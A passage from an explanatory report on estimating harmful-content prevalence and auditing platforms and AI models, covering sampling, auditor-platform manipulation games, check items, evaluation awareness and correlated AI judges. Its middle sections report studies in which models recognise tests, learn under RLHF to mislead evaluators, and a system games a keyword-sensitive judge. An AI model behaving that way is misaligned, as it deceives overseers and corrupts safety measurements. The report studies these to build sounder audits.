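Giving every item a minimum chance of selection limits the error in both cases. Suppose the analyst spreads a fifth of the 5,000 labels evenly over the million items and assigns the rest by uncertainty, so that every item has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. At a prevalence of 1%, the weighted count of harmful items then has a standard error of at most about 0.3 points, even if the classifier gives its lowest scores to all the worst content. A simple random sample of 5,000 would have a standard error of 0.14 points, so the analyst risks roughly doubling the error to get a much smaller one when the classifier works.

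### How often to relabel

If an analyst estimates each round's prevalence only from that round's random labels, the labeling schedule doesn't introduce bias. Waiting longer between rounds only makes the latest estimate older. The schedule does affect accuracy when the analyst reuses the classifier's error rates between rounds, for example to turn the share of content flagged each day into a daily prevalence estimate.

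In that case the error grows with time. If sensitivity falls by d a week, then after t weeks the adjusted count is too low by about

θ × d × t / J

If prevalence is 1% and the classifier's sensitivity falls by 5 points a week, the bias in the estimate grows by 0.064 points a week, so it exceeds the stratified sample's standard error of 0.085 points after about nine days. If sensitivity falls by one point a week, this takes almost seven weeks. The bias can exceed the standard error sooner if the false positive rate changes, because a rise of only 0.1 points in that rate adds 0.13 points to the estimate.

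The speed of adaptation isn't known in advance, but each round of labels gives some evidence about it. In the stratified example, a sample of 3,000 unflagged items contains about six harmful ones when sensitivity is 0.80 and about 18 when it is 0.40. An analyst who treated 12 or more as a warning would detect that drop in sensitivity about 95% of the time and get a false alarm in about 2% of rounds. With 500 unflagged items, the expected counts are one and three, which are too close to tell apart reliably. A rise in harm can trigger the same warning, but the labelled flagged items help separate the two explanations because they show whether harm has also risen among flagged content.

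An analyst can also spread the labels over time. A budget of 5,000 labels a quarter allows about 55 random labels a day, which together estimate the quarter's average prevalence with a standard error of 0.14 points. Drawing the whole sample from one day would give the same precision for that day but leave the rest of the quarter unmeasured. Daily sampling also lets the analyst estimate prevalence for the latest four weeks alone, although the standard error rises to 0.25 points.

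Error rates measured a month ago can still be too old to reuse. In the earlier example where producers copied whatever survived removal, sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.46 in a month.

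## How can an audit keep the measured party from preparing for it?

A random sample gives a valid estimate only if the measured party can't tell which items are in it, or can't change them before anyone labels them. Suppose an auditor draws 5,000 of the example platform's million items, and the platform learns which they are and deletes the 50 harmful ones before reviewers see them. The auditor then estimates prevalence at zero, although the true figure has fallen only from 1% to 0.995%.

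Researchers who study this problem treat an audit as a game between an auditor and a platform. What the platform can get away with depends on when it acts and what it knows at the time:

| When it acts | What it can do | What it has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the audit | Clean up the places the auditor will look, as Meta did with Ad Library searches | The auditor's topics, search terms or dates |
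| During the audit | Give the auditor different answers from the ones users get | Which requests come from the auditor |
| After the audit | Go back to its old behaviour | That the audit is over |

Three papers by an overlapping group of researchers analyse parts of this game. They study fairness audits, in which an auditor estimates how much a system's rate of favourable answers, such as loan approvals, differs between two groups of people. Much of the arithmetic also applies to prevalence, which is a single rate.

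### Changing the system afterwards

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, asked whether an auditor can choose queries that limit how a platform can later change its model. In their game, the platform first tells the auditor what type of model it uses, such as a decision tree. The auditor then sends queries, and can base each one on earlier answers. The platform answers honestly, but afterwards it can switch to any other model of the same type that gives the same answers to those queries. The requirement that these answers stay the same, called the consistency assumption, is reasonable because the auditor can repeat the queries at any time and would notice a changed answer.

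The paper proves that if the platform's type of model can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing queries beats random sampling. With a model that flexible, the answers the auditor has seen reveal nothing about the others. Wherever the auditor didn't ask, the platform could later approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other, or the reverse. If the auditor's queries cover a share c₁ of one group and c₀ of the other, the gap can therefore still vary over a range of

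2 − (c₁ + c₀)

The remaining range of possible values depends only on how many people in each group the auditor asked about, so a random sample with the same number from each group would leave the same range. After the auditor has asked about 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8, out of a maximum of 2 (from −1 to 1).

So no method beats random sampling here, but only because every method does badly. In the running example, an auditor who finds 50 harmful items among 5,000 has a good estimate of prevalence on the day of the audit. But if the platform can then change the other 995,000 items, prevalence could end up anywhere between 0.005% and 99.505%.

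The result also covers models that can fit any audit-sized set of answers while staying accurate elsewhere, and the paper argues that large models in current use can do this. In its experiments, simple linear models left the platform little room on the larger datasets, while the most flexible models came close to the maximum range on two of the three datasets. The practical answer is to keep sampling, because an audit can't bind a platform's future behaviour.

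### Knowledge that the platform lacks

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers a platform that gives the auditor special answers during the audit. To detect this, the auditor needs some idea of what honest answers would look like. The paper calls this idea the auditor's prior and represents it as the set of models the auditor would find plausible.

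An auditor's prior about which models are plausible doesn't help if the platform knows it. At least one plausible model must be fair, or the auditor could have declared the platform unfair without an audit. The platform can therefore pick a fair model from the plausible ones and return that model's answers, which makes it look both fair and honest. An auditor who relies on a public dataset for the prior has this problem, because the platform can download the dataset too.

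The paper proposes that the auditor keep a private set of labelled examples and call the platform dishonest if its answers disagree with the labels more often than a good model's would. In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, platforms could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Raising the number of examples to 5,000 reduced the hidden gap to zero in only one of four settings. In that setting, the task was to detect whether someone was smiling, which is easy for models, so the auditor could set a strict limit on errors.

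Rare harms are difficult for this method. A platform can completely hide a prevalence of 1% by changing only 1% of its answers. If honest answers already differ from the labels 10% of the time, an extra percentage point will be hard to notice.

### Hiding the sample in a larger set

In August 2026, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, proposed letting the provider see the questions while hiding which answers the auditor reads. The protocol works like this:

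1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set of queries that represents the system's normal use.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and stores the answers. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which commits it to those answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and fetches those answers by private information retrieval. Each request is an encrypted pointer to one position in the provider's table. The provider combines it with the whole table and returns a result that only the auditor can decrypt, so it never learns which answer the auditor read.
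4. The auditor calculates the gap from the answers in the subset.

The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which matters to a provider that keeps its model secret. Each retrieval from a one-gigabyte table takes about a tenth of a second.

Without this protection, cheating is easy. In the paper's example, the measured party knows the audit set of 400 queries, 200 from each group. Changing one answer moves that group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so changing two is enough to hide a gap of 0.01.

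The auditor can try to catch alterations with check items, which the paper calls canaries. These are queries to which the auditor already knows the system's real answer, for example from using the public product. If the provider alters m of n answers, there are k check items, and each has a probability q of looking like any other query to the provider, the chance of catching at least one alteration is

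1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

If the provider alters two of 400 answers and 20 of the queries are perfectly disguised check items, the chance that at least one alteration falls on a check item is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%. If the provider can recognise a fifth of the check items, the chance drops to 7.7%. Even with perfect disguise, about 270 of the 400 queries would have to be check items to raise it to 90%.

A larger candidate set forces the provider to alter more answers, but the formula depends on the share it alters. With 2,000 candidates, hiding a gap of 0.01 takes ten alterations, the same 0.5% as before. The extra protection comes from chance, because the hidden subset may show a larger gap than the full set. A provider that brings the gap exactly down to the permitted limit will therefore pass only about half the time, and it has to overcorrect to pass reliably. By the paper's formula, 220 alterations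 would let it pass at least 95% of the time, but 20 check items would have a 90% chance of detecting alterations on that scale.

That figure is probably too optimistic. The theorem proves that 220 alterations are enough for the provider, but fewer might do. If each group's rate is near 50%, the usual normal approximation implies that about 85 would be enough, and the chance of catching the provider falls to 58%.

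In the paper's experiments, the protocol roughly doubled the chance of detection for the same audit size. On one set of credit records, with 50 check items, the chance rose from 20% to 36%. This follows from the set-up, in which a provider that knows the audit set hides half of its gap, while a provider facing a hidden subset removes the whole gap to be safer.

### From fairness gaps to prevalence

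The protocol was designed for fairness gaps, but it extends to any measure where the auditor can calculate how much one answer can change the result. For prevalence, one altered answer in a sample of n changes the estimate by 1/n, so lowering an estimate from 1% to 0.5% in a known sample of 5,000 takes 25 altered answers.

A platform could deposit a frozen copy of everything it showed on a given day, with view counts, before the auditor draws a sample. Anything it deleted afterwards would still be in the copy. This would also solve the problem with Meta's Ad Library, where searching for an ad made the company more likely to remove it.

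Hiding the subset protects a prevalence estimate less, because a provider can look for harmful answers throughout the candidate set. With the example classifier, the provider could find and replace 80% of them, lowering prevalence from 1% to 0.2% in any random subset. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that a provider can still manipulate the whole candidate set. They also warn that if the set doesn't represent real use, passing the audit may mean little outside it.

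Check items can be much more effective against a provider that hides harm if the auditor chooses them well. Such a provider alters only harmful answers, so random check items mostly cover answers it has no reason to change. The auditor can instead use prompts to which the public product has already given harmful answers. If the provider replaces half of its harmful answers, each prompt has a 50% chance of exposing it, and five together have a 97% chance.

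Chatbots vary their answers, so the auditor has to compare rates of harmful answers. Suppose the public product answers the chosen prompts harmfully 80% of the time. An honest provider will give about 16 harmful answers to 20 of these prompts, and one that replaces half of its harmful answers with harmless ones will give about eight. An auditor who treats 12 or fewer as a warning will catch the dishonest provider 98% of the time and wrongly suspect the honest one 3% of the time. These prompts must stay out of the prevalence estimate, since the auditor picked them for being harmful.

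### Separate classifiers, secrecy and surprise

Many audits will have to rely on simpler measures. One is to measure with a separate classifier from the one used for removal or training. Once the example platform has deleted everything its classifier flags, that classifier can't find any of the 2,000 harmful items that remain. A second classifier with the same overall error rates, but unrelated errors, would catch 1,600 of them, and the adjusted count would give the correct 0.21%. If the two classifiers miss some of the same items and the second catches only 1,000, the adjusted count is 0.13%.

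Separate classifiers should therefore be trained on different data, unlike the two in Welbl and colleagues' detoxification study, and should preferably have different designs. The extra classifier costs money to build and run, and the analyst still needs fresh random labels to measure its error rates. For AI developers, keeping a judge out of training isn't enough if they also use its scores to decide which version of a model to release, because that too favors versions whose faults the judge misses.

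A classifier used only for measurement is easier to keep secret than one used for removal. Scammers can probe a removal classifier by seeing which ads survive, but this doesn't work on a measurement classifier because its flags don't affect individual ads. Replacing the classifier regularly limits the damage from leaks, but each replacement needs a new calibration and can create a false jump in the trend, as when Perspective API changed in May 2022. Running the old and new classifiers on the same items for a while shows how large the jump is.

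An audit should also be hard to anticipate. According to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit. Suppose a platform cuts prevalence from 1% to 0.2% for an announced week and then relaxes for the other 12 weeks of the quarter. The audit measures 0.2%, while the quarter's average is 0.94%. If the auditor spreads the same number of labels over the quarter, the estimate will average 0.94%, and the platform can improve its figure only by reducing harm for longer. Sampling throughout the quarter requires permanent access to the platform's data, which is more intrusive than a yearly inspection.

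Outside auditors can also send queries one at a time, mixed in with ordinary traffic. A platform that receives the whole audit set at once can manipulate its answers more easily because it can plan them together.

### Limits on feedback

A hidden test set can become less reliable even if nobody leaks it, because every result reveals a little about it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a model, all with a true harm rate of 1%, and tests each one on the same 5,000 hidden prompts. By chance alone, the best-scoring version will show a harm rate of about 0.6%. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the report will understate the true harm rate by about two-fifths.

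*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to answer many questions from one hidden set. The developer has a separate open set, which it can study freely. For each question, a program compares the answers from the two sets. If they are close, the program returns the open set's answer, so the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the hidden set's answer with some noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, the auditor needs a new hidden set.

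The noise is a problem for rare harms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it has to be well below 0.1 percentage points, which requires a very large hidden set. The method also protects only against learning from results, so it doesn't help if a model can recognise the hidden prompts. An auditor can get some of the same protection more simply by limiting the number of submissions, or by reporting only whether each version passed.

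### Can anyone check a secret audit?

Secrecy makes the auditor harder to hold to account. If nobody else can see the sample, the labels or the classifier, a platform can't contest a mistake, and the public can't tell whether the auditor was careless or too close to the platform. This problem is worse when a platform measures itself and asks everyone to trust the result.

But the secrecy can be limited and temporary. The auditor can publish the definition of harm, the sampling method and the formulas in advance, and keep only the choice of items secret. It can also publish a digest of the random seed before drawing the sample and reveal the seed afterwards, so that anyone with the list of items can confirm that the auditor didn't hand-pick the sample. After labelling, it can release the labels, or show them to independent reviewers if the items are private. Godinot and colleagues give a related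 reason for sampling uniformly at random in the 2026 protocol: if the auditor tailored the sample, a provider could suspect it of seeking a particular result.

Prompts and check items are no longer useful once the auditor publishes them, so the auditor has to budget for new ones. Publishing a retired classifier may also reveal weaknesses that its replacement shares. Disclosure after the audit still seems worthwhile, because hiding the items for a few weeks is enough to stop a platform from preparing for them, while permanent secrecy about the method mostly protects the auditor from criticism.

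### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently in a test without anyone at the company intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

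These models were answering a direct question, so Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model about a conversation doesn't show whether it recognised a test while answering.

The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study that altered models' internal activations, reports that awareness of a test can make a model try harder to pass, or make it more willing to comply with harmful requests because nothing real seems at stake. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models saying they are being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. By contrast, *A Calibrated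 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which such statements had little effect, but also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

If recognition does change behaviour, a random sample of test prompts measures the wrong population. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 0.2% of the time when it recognises a test and 1% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, the measured rate is

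0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 1% = 0.21%

If the model mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in real use is 0.96%, more than four times the rate in tests. More test prompts or better labels won't close this gap.

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with this. Another approach is to test on real traffic, as OpenAI does in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model grades it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify which conversations were tests, it flagged 99% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations, 5.4% of real ones and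 5.1% of simulated ones.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. Among types of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 using prompts chosen to be difficult. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. One forecast, of how often a model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before they saw the outcomes, which gives outsiders a record to check.

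The sample of real traffic left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates may not hold for them. Only the developer has this traffic, so the measured party supplies the sample. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent traffic. The same grading model produced both the forecasts and the rates after release, so the two could agree perfectly even if the model missed half of the harm.

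## What if the reference labels can be fooled too?

A random sample can be representative and still be mislabelled. Suppose producers have disguised their content so well that reviewers recognise only 70% of harmful items. If true prevalence is 1%, the estimate from a random sample will average 0.7%. With 5,000 labels, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 0.9%, which excludes the true value, and adding more labels only narrows the interval around 0.7%.

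Every method that relies on those labels inherits the error. Suppose the classifier catches 4,000 of the platform's 10,000 harmful items, all of them among the 7,000 that reviewers recognise. Its true sensitivity is 40%, but it appears to be 57% when measured against the reviewers' labels. Adjusting the count with that rate gives an estimated prevalence of 0.7%, and so do stratified sampling and PPI. Their agreement isn't evidence that the estimate is accurate, because they all use the same labels.

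Reviewers also label some harmless items as harmful. Doing this to 0.5% of harmless items would add 0.5 points to the estimate, more than offsetting the missing 0.3. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat an unexpected rise in Pinterest's figures as suspect, and ask policy experts to review the harmful labels that contributed most to the rise. That check can't find missed harm because it covers only items already labelled harmful. To find misses, Pinterest compares its language model's labels with human labels on a random subsample. This works only if the humans recognise what the model missed.

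### Can optimized outputs mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second "reward" model rating outputs in their place. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge each program.

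After the model was trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. In one version of the story task, evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before training and only 35% afterwards. In another, that share fell from 53% to 30%. The model had learned to invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

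*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) reported serious flaws in that training. The code cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answers to 86% to 88% of the questions, and the reward model never received the stories. Training under these conditions can teach a model to sound right but is unlikely to teach it to answer correctly. When the critics supplied the full stories and switched to a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argue that the missing stories were realistic because people with limited time can't check long documents either.

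The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but it does less damage to the evidence that reviewers can be fooled. Evaluators who could consult the story still missed more wrong answers after training had optimized the arguments to sound right. A scammer who learns only which ads pass review is in much the same position as a model in that flawed training set-up, because only looking honest is rewarded. How large the effect would be for reviewers of ads or chatbot answers is unknown.

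Later work supports the general mechanism. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model played a prosecutor and was rewarded for moving a juror's belief towards conviction. Training on that reward alone made misaligned strategies much more common, especially when the juror was hard to persuade. This is evidence about what the persuader learns to do, but it doesn't show how often those strategies would fool human reviewers.

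### How close do model labellers come to experts?

Language models now supply many reference labels. Dobi and colleagues report that using the models made labelling about 15 times faster and more than ten times cheaper at Pinterest, with decisions of comparable quality. For adult content, "comparable" means that the models did about as well as a single non-expert reviewer and worse than policy experts, according to a companion paper, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026).

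*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that on 80 test items, two model judges agreed with three human annotators at least as well as the humans agreed with one another. For final answers, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74. If half of a sample is unsafe, a kappa of 0.74 means agreement on about 87% of items. A labeller wrong on 13% of each class would estimate prevalence on the example platform at nearly 14%. Most harmless posts are easier to judge than test items, so the real error should be smaller.

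Models can also be more lenient than experts. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether medical answers showed appropriate uncertainty. On 50 answers, all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, but the evidence that they were more lenient than the other clinician was weaker. The paper treats its model-judged safety rates as optimistic.

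None of these comparisons used content that someone had optimized against the labeller. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving system that discovered, without being directed to it, that its judge was sensitive to keywords. The system raised its score from 23% to 80% by imitating wording that the judge scored highly.

### Can several fallible labellers replace a trusted one?

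Latent class models can estimate labellers' error rates without any known true labels. They treat each item's true label as a hidden variable and infer it from the pattern of agreement among labellers. Dawid and Skene published one in 1979 that uses the EM procedure described earlier. It estimates each item's probable label from the votes, giving more weight to labellers who seem reliable, then re-estimates each labeller's reliability from those probable labels, and repeats.

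In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate prevalence. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results, whose shares add up to one, so each population gives three independent numbers. Two populations give six, which matches the six unknowns: a prevalence for each population, plus a sensitivity and a false positive rate for each test. The populations must differ in prevalence, and each test must have the same error rates in both populations. Comparing this year's content with last year's breaks the second condition if producers have adapted in between.

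These models also assume conditional independence. Among harmful items, one labeller's miss must not make the other's miss any more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms among harmless items. A simpler case with no false alarms shows why this matters. Suppose a large random sample contains 1,000 harmful items, of which labeller A normally finds 80% and labeller B finds 60%. The analyst sees only the first three columns of numbers:

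| | A finds | B finds | Both find | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disguise | 800 | 600 | 480 | 1,000 |
| Half disguised, fooling only A | 400 | 600 | 240 | 1,000 |
| Half disguised, fooling both | 400 | 300 | 240 | 500 |

In every row B finds 60% of the items that A finds, so the analyst takes B's sensitivity to be 60% and divides B's count by 0.6. This works even when producers have fooled A on half of the items, as long as B's errors are unrelated to A's. When the disguise fools both, the method counts only the undisguised items, and the results match those from a sample with 500 harmful items and no disguise. Adding a term for shared errors doesn't solve the problem, because the model then has more unknowns than two labellers' votes can determine.

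A disguise aimed at one labeller will often fool others, since making a scam look like an honest ad doesn't depend on who is reading it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives some idea of how much safety judges struggle with the same outputs. Three of the four judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on outputs that every other judge had got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, the two accuracies would have been about the same.

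### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of the increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar mistakes among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

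*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those figures probably exaggerate how much the models share blind spots, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular blind spot.

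Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem more directly, for judges that choose the better of two answers. With n judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information about the average error rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Their main panel of ten had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the results for some panels were:

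| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight models | 5 | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet their majority vote was less accurate than the models were on average. Mixing in weaker models helped here because they made different mistakes. But on a general benchmark, the leading models' vote was more accurate than the mixed panel's, so diversity alone isn't a reliable guide to choosing judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure the judges' accuracy and shared errors.

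Agreement among judges can't replace those trusted labels. For several of the harmful requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost completely but were consistently wrong according to the human labels. Their average scores also had no clear relationship with human ratings.

### Tax evasion and doping

Tax authorities have long used random audits to estimate evasion, but wealthy taxpayers have reasons to defeat them. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) studied 105,167 random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the tax years 2006 to 2013. The auditors found about 4% to 5% of income unreported in most income groups, but only 0.6% in the top 0.01%. A crackdown on foreign banks then led thousands of people to disclose offshore accounts. Random audits had already covered 187 of these people and had flagged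 an offshore violation in fewer than five cases. That comparison may understate detection, because anyone caught earlier would have been less likely to appear on the later list, but detection rates in the full audit sample were also extremely low. The IRS scales up its estimates because some examiners find more evasion than others, but that adjustment can't be relied on for evasion that no examiner had the tools to find. Guyton and colleagues stress that this was a limit of the audit procedures at the time and not necessarily of random audits in general.

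Anonymous surveys of athletes strongly suggest that drug tests miss a lot of doping, but they don't settle how much. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011. Each athlete thought of someone's date of birth, which determined whether they answered a question about that birthday or one about doping. Nobody else could know which question a "yes" referred to, but the researchers could estimate how many "yes" answers came from the birthday question and subtract them. They estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. According to the University of Tübingen, 0.5% and 3.6% of drug tests at the events were positive, though a test covers less than a year. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues,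 2022) reported only 21.2% and 10.6% from a different anonymous method used at the same events. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) replied that this second method also put supplement use at 8.6%, when other research suggests about 70%. Allowing for athletes who lost count of their answers raised the method's doping estimates to 36.7% and 39.9%. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled many such surveys and found past-year rates between 8.7% and 15.5%, but most of those surveys covered less elite competition.

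### Evidence with different blind spots

In both fields, people discovered the problem through evidence that the usual methods of hiding it didn't affect. A bank still has records of an account hidden from an auditor, and an athlete can anonymously admit to taking a drug that leaves no trace in blood. For online content, similar sources of evidence include user surveys, reports from victims and test items with known labels.

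A survey can ask a random sample of users whether an ad has cheated them. A well-written scam may fool a reviewer, but a buyer whose goods never arrive will usually notice. Victims who never realise what happened can't report it, though, and people who weren't cheated may say yes by mistake. If scams have cheated 1% of users and 2% of the rest mistakenly say yes, the survey gives about 3%. Randomised questions protect privacy, but many respondents don't follow the instructions. *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research* (2026) puts the average share who don't at nearly 29%. A survey also counts people, so its result can't be compared directly with prevalence by views.

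Victim reports arrive continuously and cost little. But Dobi and colleagues point out that users under-report many harms, and some don't report content they were looking for. At Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Reports can still reveal a kind of harm that reviewers have been mistakenly approving, even when the number of reports is a poor guide to how common that harm is.

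An auditor can measure how much harm reviewers catch by slipping test items with known labels into the review queue. Suppose the reviewers catch 90% of the harmful test items but only 70% of real harm, because the test items use older tricks. Dividing the sample's 0.7% by 0.9 gives 0.78%, which is closer to the true 1% but still too low. If the test items are harder to catch than real harm, the corrected estimate will be too high. The most useful test items would be current scams that the auditor has confirmed some other way, such as by buying the product.

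Investigators can also look much harder at a random sample of items that reviewers passed. In the example, about 0.3% of those items are harmful, so 1,000 investigations would turn up about three. Finding three would add 0.3 percentage points to the estimate, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. This takes a lot of work and gives an imprecise answer, but it provides direct evidence of what reviewers miss.

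Petróczi and colleagues warn against trusting the highest figure when these sources disagree, which assumes that people hide harm and never exaggerate it. It is better to also ask about something whose prevalence is already known, as in the supplement question, because the answers can reveal which method is producing bad estimates.

### When the definition moves

Sometimes reviewers disagree because they have different ideas of what counts as harmful, and more careful investigation won't resolve that. Suppose everyone agrees that 1% of items are harmful, and each reviewer has an even chance of calling any given item in another 2% harmful. With three reviewers per item, the same labels give a prevalence of 1.25% if all three must agree, 2% by majority vote, and 2.75% if one is enough.

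Labels also depend on who does the labelling. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that crowdworkers' demographics affected how they applied five labels for harmful election-related posts. Using models as labellers doesn't remove this problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that how much judges disagree with each other depends on the safety criterion, and that they are better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in fields such as finance. Ruiz (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, found that larger models tended to do best on social media posts where people agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where people disagreed, which testing only on clear cases would hide.

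The measured harm rate also depends on the cutoff for counting an output as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had labellers rate outputs from 1 to 5 and counted a 3, meaning partial compliance with significant caveats, as harmful. Counting only 4s and 5s would have lowered the harm rate for the same outputs and ratings. Tax researchers face a similar choice when the line between legal avoidance and evasion is unclear, and Guyton and colleagues follow the auditors' recommendations.

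Pinterest labels each day's sample under the policy in force that day, so a policy change can create a jump in the trend. If a platform with 1% scam ads widens its policy to cover misleading ads, which make up another 1.5%, measured prevalence rises from 1% to 2.5%. The analyst can separate the effect of the policy change from a real change in the ads by labelling one sample under both definitions, and by keeping old samples for reviewers to relabel later.

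Producers can adapt to the definition as well as to the reviewers. If a policy bans ads that promise rapid weight loss, a seller can delete the promise and imply it with before-and-after photographs. A reviewer who marks the new ad as harmless may be applying the policy correctly. Prevalence under that policy really has fallen, although buyers may be just as misled as before.

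## What do platforms and AI developers publish, and would it survive adaptation?

Meta, YouTube and Pinterest estimate prevalence by sampling what users viewed, having people or a language model label the sample, and calculating the harmful share from the labels, rather than by counting what a classifier flags. Producers can't tell which views the company will sample, and the sample can include content that fooled the moderation classifier. The main dangers are that producers also fool the labellers, or that the company prepares for its own measurement.

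### Meta's prevalence figures

Because Facebook samples views, its estimate covers harmful posts that people saw before moderators removed them, posts that moderators wrongly left up, and posts that nobody detected.

The results can still be hard to interpret. For example, the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled in 18 months. Starting with Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company's explanation changed almost every time the figure moved:

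| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of violating content, and work to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q2 2025 | Increased | Changes to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and review workflows |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
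| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise in measured prevalence "largely" to new reviewer training and workflows, but doesn't give the size of the effect. Because reviewer training changes the labels and not what users see, part of the rise isn't real.

Meta attributed increases in the reported prevalence of nudity on Instagram in three consecutive quarters of 2025 mainly to changes in measurement or labelling. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said that views of this content hadn't actually increased. It could demonstrate this by publishing results for one sample labelled under both the old and new procedures.

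These revisions may also indicate how much reviewers miss. The last of these increases raised the Instagram figure by about half. If better labelling explains the whole increase and the new labels are right, the earlier reviewers had recognised only about two-thirds of the violating views.

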